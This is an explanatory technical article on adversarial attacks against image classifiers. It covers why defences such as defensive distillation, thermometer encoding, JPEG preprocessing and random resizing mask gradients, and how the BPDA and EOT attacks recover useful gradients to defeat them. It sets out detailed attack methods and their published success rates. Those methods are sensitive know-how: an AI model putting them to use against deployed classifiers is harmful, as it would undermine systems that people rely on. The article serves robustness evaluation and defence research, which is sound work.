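# Why defences against adversarial examples leak gradient information, and what BPDA, EOT and reparameterisation show about it

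## What it means for a defence to leak gradient information

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. For example, a classifier may label a photograph of a car as a cat after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers described the effect in neural networks in 2013 and have proposed many defences since. Many of these defences made the harmful changes harder to compute without making the classifier better at handling them, and attackers usually found another way to compute them.

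### Input gradients and projected gradient descent

An image classifier takes pixel values between 0 and 1 and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, and the classifier picks the most probable class. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability.

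After training has adjusted a network's weights to lower the loss, an attacker changes the input image to raise it, leaving the weights alone. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker also has a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed under some measure of distance. For example, the ℓ∞ norm allows no pixel to change by more than ε, while the ℓ2 norm limits the straight-line distance between the original and changed images.

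Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack. It repeats the step

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big)$$

where L is the loss, y the correct label, α the step size and Π the operation that returns the image to the allowed region. An older and cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

Suppose a two-class classifier receives an image of two pixels, (0.6, 0.4), and the correct class leads the other by a logit margin of z = 40x₁ − 30x₂ − 10. For this image z = 2, so the correct class has a probability of about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. The loss gradient is roughly (−4.8, 3.6), so the attacker can raise the loss by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. With ε = 0.03 and steps of 0.02, the first step leads to (0.58, 0.42), where the margin is 0.6 and the loss is 0.44. The second step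 would lead to (0.56, 0.44), which is outside the budget, so PGD clips the image to (0.57, 0.43), where z = −0.1 and the classifier picks the wrong class.

Attacks on real networks do the same with thousands of pixels. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations per attack. They most often let each pixel value change by at most 0.031 (an ℓ∞ limit), which is about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in a standard digital image.

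### What leaks

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and may do. In the white-box model that Athalye and colleagues adopt, the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the whole defence. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker knows the distribution but not the values drawn at test time.

No secret can escape from a defence whose weights and code the attacker already holds. What survives is information about which changes to the image raise the loss. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel before classification. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the ordinary gradient calculation returns nothing of use. But the classifier behind the rounding step still reacts to changes in the picture, and the attacker can study that classifier directly. Gradient leakage, in this sense, means that an attacker can recover a loss-raising direction although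 the defence's own derivative is missing or useless. (The same phrase also names the reconstruction of private training data from gradients that participants share while training a model together, which is a different problem.)

Leakage is possible because a derivative describes infinitely small changes to an image, while an adversarial example lies a finite distance away. The loss can be flat around an image and still rise steeply 0.03 further on. A defence that only flattens the loss near the image removes the gradient an attacker would follow, but the adversarial example is still there.

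### Defensive distillation and the origin of gradient masking

Defensive distillation, introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), is the historical example. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before computing the probabilities, so a high temperature makes them more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, say 100, and records its probabilities for every training image, perhaps 80% for a seven and 20% for a one. The defender then trains a second network with the same architecture on these soft labels, again at temperature 100, and sets the temperature back to 1 at test time.

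Papernot and colleagues tested distillation against an attack that alters a small number of pixels by a large amount. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% against an ordinary network to 0.45% against the distilled one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Gradients almost disappeared as well. Of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 7,908 had a mean gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ at temperature 100, compared with 8 without distillation. They took this to mean that the network had become smoother and less sensitive to its input. Their intuition was that resetting the temperature to 1 did not change this sensitivity, but they said the point needed formal analysis.

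Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, pointed out that a network whose logits are divided by 100 during training compensates by producing logits about 100 times larger. They found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one. When the temperature is reset to 1, these large logits are no longer scaled down, so the softmax saturates and gives one class a probability of practically 1 and the others practically 0.

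Multiplying the two-pixel classifier's logits by 100 raises the margin for the original image to 200. The wrong class then has a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷, and every entry of the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁸³ in magnitude. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is around 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the gradient as zero and PGD does not move. The decision boundary, the line on which the margin is zero, stays in the same place, so the classifier still gets (0.57, 0.43) wrong, and with far more confidence.

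In the toy case, dividing the logits by 100 brings the gradient back. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, did the same to real distilled networks, along with two smaller changes to the attack. On MNIST, they could get 96.4% of images classified as a wrong class chosen by the attacker, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their longer paper introduced stronger attacks that work on the logits and so avoid the softmax. These succeeded on every image, so the distances from the original images to the adversarial examples can be compared with and without distillation.

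| Mean distance to an adversarial example (random target class) | Ordinary network | Distilled network, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. That seems slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance to adversarial examples grew by around 80%. But the new distance, 0.023, is still only about six brightness levels, and the gradients had shrunk by many orders of magnitude. On MNIST, they also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and distance.

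However, distillation still resists the fast gradient sign method after an attacker divides the logits by T, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. So removing the known cause of a zero gradient does not guarantee that every gradient-based attack will work.

The term gradient masking comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot and colleagues. It covers techniques that produce a model without useful gradients, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no gradient to follow. The paper argues that hiding the directions in which a model is sensitive does not help much, because an attacker can discover them in other ways, such as by training a substitute network to imitate the model using only the labels it returns. The substitute is not distilled and has ordinary gradients. Adversarial examples made on it with the fast gradient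 sign method fooled the distilled network at every temperature tested, while the same method failed when applied directly to the distilled network.

Attacks like this, which carry adversarial examples from one model to another, are called transfer attacks. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation made transfer harder but didn't prevent it. For nearly all the examples to transfer, the attacker had to push them about twice as far into the wrong class, measured in logits. A year later, in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel revised their defence and accepted that the original version had destroyed the gradients that some attacks need, without reducing the model's error.

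*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* also compared gradient masking with what its authors took to be real robustness. They trained classifiers on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method. With a training budget of 0.15 and an attack budget of 0.3, direct attacks succeeded 10.12% of the time and attacks through a substitute model 38.54%, even though an attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who can't. With a training budget of 0.3, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. The authors concluded that defending against larger, finite changes was more promising. They may well be right, but they tested only single-step attacks, and later results give a reason to distrust the second pair of rates.

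Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on single-step adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255. It classified 71% of clean images correctly, and the fast gradient sign method at 8/255 raised that to 77%. Under PGD with the same budget, accuracy was 0%. When Gomes followed the gradient away from an image in networks of this kind, the loss rose sharply very close to the image and then fell, so a single large step lands beyond the peak. This loss surface emerged in training rather than by design, because its shape defeats the attack that supplies the training examples.

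### Obfuscated gradients and the 2018 survey

Athalye and colleagues separated cases like that one from defences whose design necessarily masks gradients. They called this second kind of masking obfuscated gradients, because the designer has obscured the gradient, whether on purpose or not. They distinguished three types and proposed an attack for each.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. They arise where a defence contains a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or where the arithmetic is unstable. Defensive distillation, in which gradients round to zero, would probably count as shattering, though "vanishing" describes the symptom better. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) attacks such defences by running the real defence forwards and using a differentiable approximation to compute the gradient.

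Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time, for instance when a defence resizes each image by a random amount. The gradient for one random draw may be a poor estimate of the gradient for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws.

Vanishing or exploding gradients often come from defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. Differentiating through the loop multiplies many derivatives together, and the product can shrink towards zero or become extremely large. The attacker can use reparameterisation, which means writing the image as x = h(z), with h chosen so that the defence leaves h(z) unchanged, and searching over z.

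The matching is looser in practice than this suggests. Athalye and colleagues filed PixelDefend, for example, under vanishing gradients and attacked it with BPDA.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined the defences in nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed robustness to white-box attackers. It excluded two defences with mathematical proofs of robustness and one that claimed only to resist attackers without access to the model. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks using BPDA, EOT and reparameterisation broke six of the seven completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially.

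| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detects odd inputs by distances to their neighbours) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations (JPEG compression and others) | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (drops neurons at random) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
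| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards a more probable one) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (replaces the image with a similar generated one) | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |
| *No obfuscated gradients:* adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| *No obfuscated gradients:* cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

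Adversarial training here means the method from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which trains the network on adversarial examples instead of the original images. The cascade version also trains on adversarial examples made using an earlier model. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

The count of seven needs two qualifications. The researchers who proposed the local intrinsic dimensionality method told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reports that the 0% accuracy for stochastic activation pruning came from a faulty implementation of the defence. The original attack fails on a correct implementation, but a different attack using BPDA reduces accuracy to 0.1%. The defence therefore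 still counts as broken, though the 2018 paper had not shown this.

For any defence of this kind, whether an attacker can recover a useful direction is a separate question from whether the model is vulnerable once the attacker has it. For defensive distillation, the answer to both is yes. For adversarial training, PGD finds useful directions without any special technique, but the network still classifies 47% of the images correctly. Defense-GAN's result is harder to interpret. Its 55% accuracy under attack could mean that some of the images are safe within the budget, or that the stand-in gave a poor direction. We can't tell which from this figure alone, because it is only an upper bound on accuracy under the best attack.

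## Thermometer encoding and JPEG: replacing a step function's derivative

Thermometer encoding replaces every colour value in an image with a string of ones and zeros before the network sees it. With l levels, the k-th entry of the string is

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x > k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, a value of 0.66 exceeds the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6, so it becomes 1111110000. A value of 0.69 becomes the same string, while 0.71 becomes 1111111000.

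The idea comes from a common explanation of adversarial examples, that neural networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so thousands of tiny changes in the right directions add up to a large change in the output. A network that receives strings can give each threshold its own weight, so its response need not be proportional to brightness. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman et al., 2018) presented evidence that the encoding helps networks find less linear decision boundaries, and reported that it raised the best known accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%.

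Thermometer encoding is a step function, so its derivative is zero between thresholds and undefined at each threshold. The network's gradient with respect to the encoded string may be useful, but when an attacker applies the chain rule, it is multiplied by the encoding's derivative of zero. This is a shattered gradient, and PGD can't use it to update the input.

### The real defence forwards, a stand-in backwards

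Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the network on the image and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts from the loss and multiplies by the derivative of each step in turn until it reaches the pixels. BPDA replaces the derivative of one step in the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

The simplest version applies to a defence that puts a preprocessing step g in front of a classifier f, where g(x) is close to x. Rounding and image compression are both like this. Athalye and colleagues reasoned that if g(x) ≈ x, then the derivative of g is roughly that of the identity function, which is 1. The attacker therefore uses

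$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

In practice, each iteration of the attack has four steps:

1. Apply the real g to the current image.
2. Classify the result and compute the loss.
3. Work backwards as far as g(x), which gives the gradient with respect to the processed image.
4. Treat that as the gradient with respect to x, take a PGD step on x, and return to the allowed region.

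The two-pixel classifier from the previous section has margin z = 40x₁ − 30x₂ − 10. If a defender rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, the image (0.66, 0.44) becomes (0.7, 0.4), where z = 6. The true gradient is zero, but BPDA uses the gradient at (0.7, 0.4), which is about (−0.10, 0.07), so a step of 0.02 per pixel leads to (0.64, 0.46). This rounds to (0.6, 0.5), where z = −1, and the classifier picks the wrong class.

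Rounding has made this image easier to attack. Without it, the lowest margin within a budget of 0.03 is 1.1, so the image is still classified correctly. But rounding protects the image (0.6, 0.4) from the previous section, because every change within the budget rounds back to the original image.

The identity version is older than the attack. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, called it the straight-through estimator and credited the idea to Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted to train networks containing neurons that output only 0 or 1, which also lack a usable derivative. They described the estimator as biased. It has the right sign for a single layer of such neurons, but they noted that this isn't guaranteed when the gradient passes through several layers.

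The identity can't stand in for thermometer encoding, which turns one number into ten. The general form of BPDA therefore allows any differentiable approximation of any layer. For the thermometer, Athalye and colleagues used a clipped line for each entry:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big)$$

They wrote that rounding this function down recovers τ. This looks like a slip, because rounding down gives 0 for every pixel value below 1, while rounding up gives the right string. The attack needs only the derivative, which is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so the attacker's gradient for a pixel is the sum of the network's gradients for all the entries currently equal to 1.

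This is a crude approximation. Brightening a pixel from 0.66 to 0.71 switches on the seventh entry, but the sum leaves out that entry's gradient. Darkening the pixel slightly can switch off only the sixth entry, but the sum weights all six lit entries equally. The approximation presumably works because the network tends to respond similarly to neighbouring thresholds, though the method doesn't ensure this.

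### Why the real defence stays in the forward pass

An attacker could also replace the defence with its stand-in on both the forward and backward passes, and attack the resulting smooth model. Athalye and colleagues found this many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding, and completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

For a pixel of 0.66, the real thermometer encoding is six ones and four zeros, but the clipped lines output 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. The network was trained only on ones and zeros, so there is little reason to expect its gradient at these fractions to resemble its gradient at the real encoding. If the attacker keeps the real encoding in the forward pass, they evaluate the network's gradient at the input it actually receives, and the only error comes from the replaced derivative.

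It also means that the loss at each iteration is the loss of the defended model, so the attacker can tell when an image has fooled the model. An attack on the smooth model would be a transfer attack, and the real encoding might turn the images it finds back into harmless ones.

The price is speed. Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often takes more iterations than an ordinary attack.

### What the attack did to thermometer encoding

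Buckman et al. had tried to attack their own defence with Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent, a method they built to search over the strings, which are discrete. They also used seven steps of it to generate examples for adversarial training. The results on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031, were as follows.

| Attack | Accuracy, thermometer encoding alone | Accuracy, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
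| Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent | 50% | 80% |
| Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model | not reported | 67% |
| BPDA | 0% | 30% |

When a thermometer-encoded network had no adversarial training, BPDA reduced its accuracy to 1% at half the perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the encoding alone gave no measurable improvement over a standard network.

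Even before anyone had applied BPDA, the transfer result showed that the white-box attack was missing some adversarial examples. As with the substitute models in the previous section, examples made without the defended network's gradients lowered its accuracy more than the white-box attack did, even though that attack had full access to the network.

The 30% is harder to interpret, but it suggests that thermometer encoding made the adversarially trained network less robust, since adversarial training on ordinary pixels leaves 47% accuracy at the same budget. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to the attack used in training, which was too weak to prepare the network for the stronger examples generated with BPDA.

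### JPEG and the other input transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, 2017) tried to remove adversarial changes from ImageNet photographs before classification. They wanted the transformation to be complex, non-differentiable and preferably random, and argued that this would make the classifier hard to attack even for someone who knew the transformation. They dismissed median filtering as probably weak because an attacker can differentiate through it. They also listed differentiability as a disadvantage of adversarial training.

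Their experiments didn't test the claim about informed attackers. In their "gray-box" setting, the attacker knew the network's architecture and weights but not the defence. Even there, bit-depth reduction and JPEG were weak once the attacker targeted networks trained on transformed images. The other three transformations did better, with up to 50% of adversarial images classified correctly.

Athalye and colleagues then attacked all five defences, knowing how each one worked. For two of them, they only had to replace the transformation with the identity function in the backward pass. They used EOT where the transformation was random.

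| Transformation | What it does | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | Keeps 3 bits per colour value, or 8 levels | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG compression | Compresses and decompresses at quality 75 out of 100 | BPDA with the identity |
| Cropping and rescaling | Averages predictions over 30 random crops | EOT |
| Total variance minimisation | Drops pixels at random and rebuilds the simplest image that fits the rest | BPDA and EOT |
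| Image quilting | Rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs | BPDA and EOT |

With the strongest of these defences, accuracy fell from above 60% under the original attacks to 0% under the new ones, and the attacker could always choose which wrong class the model predicted.

Quilting is the most surprising failure. Its database holds a million patches, each five pixels square, and the classifier sees only pixels from this database. But the attacker's image still determines which patches the defence selects, and this evidently gives the attacker enough control to defeat it. After corresponding with the defence's designers, Athalye and colleagues add that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know the exact quilting process.

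Their paper's summary table gives the size of the changes as 0.005, but the text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05 and equates this with 1% of the image's ℓ2 norm. The smaller figure is probably correct, because if typical pixel values are around 0.5, a 1% change has a root-mean-square size of about 0.005.

### A staircase that looks like the identity

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, described an even simpler defence, which rounds each input up to the next multiple of 1/255. Plotted from 0 to 1, this staircase function looks like a straight line, and inserting it into a network changes almost nothing except the precision. But its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Replacing the vertical jumps with steep ramps makes the function continuous, but a randomly chosen point will still usually land on a flat part.

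Goodfellow criticised CLEVER, a score that estimates how far an image is from the nearest adversarial example by sampling gradients around it. With the staircase function in place, every sampled gradient is zero, so a fragile network scores as extremely robust.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answered in *On Extensions of CLEVER* by computing the gradients with BPDA. They used 100 ImageNet photographs, skipping those the network got wrong, and the same 3-bit and JPEG settings as Guo and colleagues. The estimated distance to a randomly chosen wrong class was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 with bit-depth reduction and 0.278 with JPEG. Across all the target classes tried, the transformations lowered the estimated distance by 19% to 28%.

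This corrects the score, but it's weak evidence that the transformations are useless. Using the identity function on the backward pass means assuming that the transformation doesn't block anything, so the method could hardly have detected protection from the rounding itself. The successful attacks are better evidence because they fooled the complete defended model.

### Why a wrong derivative works

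Athalye and colleagues explained that BPDA works because its approximate gradients are useful enough when averaged over many iterations. A rough calculation, not from their paper, suggests that averaging over pixels also matters.

Suppose a defence rounds pixel values to steps of 0.1, and the image's values are spread evenly within those steps. The attacker brightens every pixel by 0.031. About 31% of the pixels cross into the next step and jump by 0.1, while the rest don't change. The mean change is 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.031, which matches the change given by treating the rounding as the identity, whereas the true derivative gives zero.

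The prediction is wrong for every pixel, but the errors largely cancel when averaged over many pixels. The change in one pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.046. If the pixels' positions within their steps are independent, the average change over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image has a standard deviation of 0.0008. For the two-pixel classifier, the standard deviation of the average is 0.033, which is larger than the change itself. This is why rounding could protect one of the toy images and expose the other.

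The argument relies on the classifier responding roughly to a weighted sum of many small changes, without a few pixels dominating. Thermometer encoding was supposed to remove this near-linearity. The argument also relies on pixel values being evenly spread, which fails for large areas of uniform colour, where all the pixels may cross a threshold together or not at all.

If a defender added random noise of up to half a step before rounding, the average output would be x, and the derivative of that average would be 1. The identity therefore gives the correct derivative for a slightly noisy version of the defence. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) argues similarly that, in training, a stand-in derivative approximates the true gradient of a network with added noise, and that the shape of the stand-in corresponds to the distribution of the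 noise.

For a single pixel, there is also a bound that needs no assumption about how values are spread. Suppose g never moves a value by more than a, so |g(x) − x| ≤ a. Over a distance s, the change in g differs from s by

$$g(x+s) - g(x) - s = \big[g(x+s) - (x+s)\big] - \big[g(x) - x\big]$$

Each bracket is at most a in size, so the difference is at most 2a. Dividing by s gives

$$\left|\frac{g(x+s)-g(x)}{s} - 1\right| \le \frac{2a}{s}$$

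The average slope over a distance s is therefore within 2a/s of the identity's slope. With 255 steps and rounding to the nearest, a is about 0.002, so over a distance of 0.031 the slope is within 13% of 1 for every pixel. With steps of 0.1, a is 0.05 and the bound over the same distance is 3.2, which is too loose to guarantee the right sign. For coarse steps like these, the justification for using the identity depends on the averaging.

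The bound says nothing about the slope at a point. Consider

$$g(x) = x + a\sin(x/b), \qquad g'(x) = 1 + \frac{a}{b}\cos(x/b)$$

This function stays within a of the identity however small b is. But with a = 0.001 and b = 0.0001, its derivative ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative at about 47% of points. An attacker who followed the exact derivative would move almost half the pixels the wrong way. Over a distance of 0.031, the function's average slope is within 7% of 1, so the identity's derivative is a much better guide than the exact one. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can help on networks that are already differentiable, and this is a simple case where it would.

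So a stand-in that is close to the defence is guaranteed to give a good direction only over distances much larger than the gap between them. The bound is of little use when a purifier moves the image further than the attacker can, or when learned compression rebuilds much of the image's detail. It also covers only g, so the attacker could still get a wrong direction if the classifier reacts strongly to the small differences between g(x) and x.

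### What theory proves about the straight-through estimator

Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* that using a wrong derivative can lower a network's training loss. Their network has two linear layers with a step between them that outputs 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. The inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and a network of the same form with unknown weights produces the labels. The theorems concern the expected loss, as if there were infinitely many training examples.

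This averaging matters. For one example, the loss is a staircase in the first layer's weights w, with zero derivative almost everywhere. The expected loss is smooth wherever w is neither zero nor exactly in line with the true weights w*, so it has a proper gradient. Yin and colleagues could then compare this gradient with the one that a stand-in produces on average. For the identity, the inner product of the two is

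$$\frac{\sin\theta}{(\sqrt{2\pi})^3\,\lVert w\rVert}\,(v^\top v^*)^2 \ \ge\ 0$$

where θ is the angle between w and w*, and v and v* are the current and true weights of the second layer. The inner product is never negative, so the stand-in's direction is never more than 90 degrees away from the true gradient. With ReLU, which outputs max(x, 0), as the stand-in, the inner product is half as large but still never negative.

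A positive inner product isn't enough for training to succeed. With ReLU or a version clipped at 1, the expected loss falls at every step and training converges to a local minimum or a saddle point, provided the steps are small enough and the weights stay away from zero. With the identity, the stand-in gradient generally doesn't vanish at certain local minima, so training can approach such a minimum and then move away as the loss rises.

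Yin and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network with 4-bit activations. Accuracy was 91.24% with the clipped ReLU and 54.16% with the identity. When they continued training from the good solution with the identity, the loss rose even at a tiny learning rate. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) reports that using the identity in a hidden layer kept test accuracy below about 93%, while another estimator exceeded 98%.

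None of this proves that BPDA works, because the theorems are about adjusting weights over an infinite supply of random data, while an attacker adjusts one image against fixed weights in a much deeper network. The instability may also matter less to an attacker, who can stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, without settling at the point of highest loss. But the choice of stand-in affects how many mistakes the attacker finds, and a poor one makes the defence look stronger than it is.

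## Random resizing and random pruning: averaging over the defence's randomness

Unlike rounding, which leaves an attacker without a useful derivative, a randomised defence can leave every derivative intact. It can still hinder the attacker because the defender makes a new random choice after the attacker has computed the gradient.

One of the ICLR 2018 defences, by Xie and colleagues, adds a random step before an ImageNet classifier, resizing a 299 × 299 image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and placing it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues tested three attacks, computed without the random step, with a single fixed combination, and with a small fixed set of combinations. The last was the strongest, and left 32.8% accuracy on images the classifier had originally got right. They dismissed an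 attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible" and said it might not converge.

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) puts the randomness inside the network. In each layer, it sets some neurons' outputs to zero at random, with probabilities that depend on each output's size, and scales up the rest to compensate. The original evaluation used only attacks that take a single step along a single gradient.

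### The gradient of an average

If the defender draws a transformation t from a distribution T, the attacker can look for an image with a high loss on average:

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big]$$

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) uses the fact that the gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from k draws:

$$\nabla_x J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x)), y\big)$$

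For random resizing, J is a weighted sum of 12,528 terms, so its derivative is the weighted sum of their derivatives. For continuous randomness, such as Gaussian noise, J is an integral. The derivative can be moved inside the integral if the loss is differentiable for almost every draw and the gradients near x stay below a bound whose average over the draws is finite. If a transformation has no useful derivative, the attacker can combine EOT with BPDA. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) did this against random transformations that had weakened the strongest attack in its experiments.

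The distribution T must also not depend on x, and SAP breaks this condition because its pruning probabilities depend on the neurons' outputs. Suppose a neuron has a positive output h, survives with probability p = ch, and has its output divided by p when it survives. Its average output is p × h/p = h, so the derivative of the average is 1. But whenever the neuron survives, its output is h/(ch) = 1/c, which is constant. Every draw therefore has a derivative of zero, and averaging more draws doesn't help because their derivatives leave out the effect of h on the chance of survival.

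This is much simpler than SAP, but it might help explain why the 2018 attack failed on a correct implementation and an attack with BPDA succeeded. If the backward pass treated the whole pruning step as the identity, the neuron would get a derivative of 1.

### Averaging losses and averaging outputs

EOT usually averages losses, while a defender who combines several random predictions averages outputs or takes a vote. An attack can change the input in different directions depending on which of these it optimises.

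Suppose there are two classes and two equally likely draws, and the correct class has a probability of 0.98 under one draw and 0.02 under the other. The average of the two cross-entropy losses is 1.97, but the loss of the average probability, 0.5, is 0.69. Cross-entropy weights each draw's gradient by the probability of the wrong class, so when the attacker averages losses, 98% of the weight goes to the draw that already gives the wrong answer. If the attacker averages the logits first and then computes the loss, both draws get the same weight.

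Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, compared these options. Averaging losses gave the weakest attack, averaging probabilities was better and averaging logits was best. The ranking followed the variance of the gradient estimates, which was highest when they averaged losses. They preferred a loss equal to the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, computed on the averaged logits. They describe its gradient estimates as unbiased, which is right as long as the same wrong class has the largest averaged logit in every set of draws.

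### What EOT did to the two defences

EOT reduced the accuracy of the classifier defended by random resizing from 32.8% to 0.0% at ε = 0.031, and the classifier output the attacker's chosen wrong class every time. Athalye and colleagues explained that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set of combinations. EOT avoids this by drawing new combinations at every step.

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) gives the attack's settings as 1,000 steps with 30 random draws per step. That makes 30,000 gradient computations per image, more than twice the number of possible combinations. So the attack that Xie and colleagues thought impossible was feasible but took a lot of computation. An exact average over every combination would also have been feasible for a single step.

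For SAP, Athalye and colleagues averaged over k = 10 draws. They also had to stop the gradients from exploding when the backward pass divided by numbers close to zero. Accuracy fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. These results come from the faulty implementation described earlier, so they are weak evidence about SAP itself.

A randomised classifier can also get an image wrong by chance. If it classifies an image correctly 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance of at least one mistake in ten tries. Athalye and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter test, in which an attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong all ten times. Under this test, an image with a 50% error rate counts as a successful attack about once in a thousand attempts, and one with a 90% error rate does so 35% of the time. Random resizing still had 0.0% accuracy under the stricter test, and SAP (in the same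 faulty implementation) had less than 10% at ε = 0.031.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that a random defence's average output is itself a deterministic classifier, and argues that researchers should judge attacks against that classifier, using enough draws to approximate it well. Ten draws is a small sample by that standard, but if all ten give wrong answers, the error rate for that image is above 74% at 95% confidence.

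### How many draws an attacker needs

Suppose the average gradient has length 1 and the random part of a single gradient has length r. Averaging k independent draws shrinks the random part to r/√k. In thousands of dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so the estimate has a length of about √(1 + r²/k) by Pythagoras. Its alignment with the true average, meaning the cosine of the angle between them, is therefore

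$$\cos\phi \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/k}}$$

If the noise is three times as large as the signal (r = 3), the alignment is 0.32 with one draw, 0.73 with 10 and 0.88 with 30.

The number of possible transformations doesn't appear in this formula, so a defence with a billion combinations is no harder to average over than one with a hundred if the gradients vary by the same amount. Correlated draws help less, which is another reason a fixed set of patterns was a poor choice.

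### Why an accurate random defence leaks

To be useful, a randomised defence has to classify ordinary images correctly under most of its random draws. Its average output is then an accurate, deterministic classifier, which has a gradient like any other. An attacker who knows the distribution of the draws can compute this average as well as the defender can, even if the defender keeps the next draw secret.

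*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that, under an EOT attack on random cropping and rescaling, the average probability of the attacker's chosen class rose from 0 towards 1 as the number of iterations grew.

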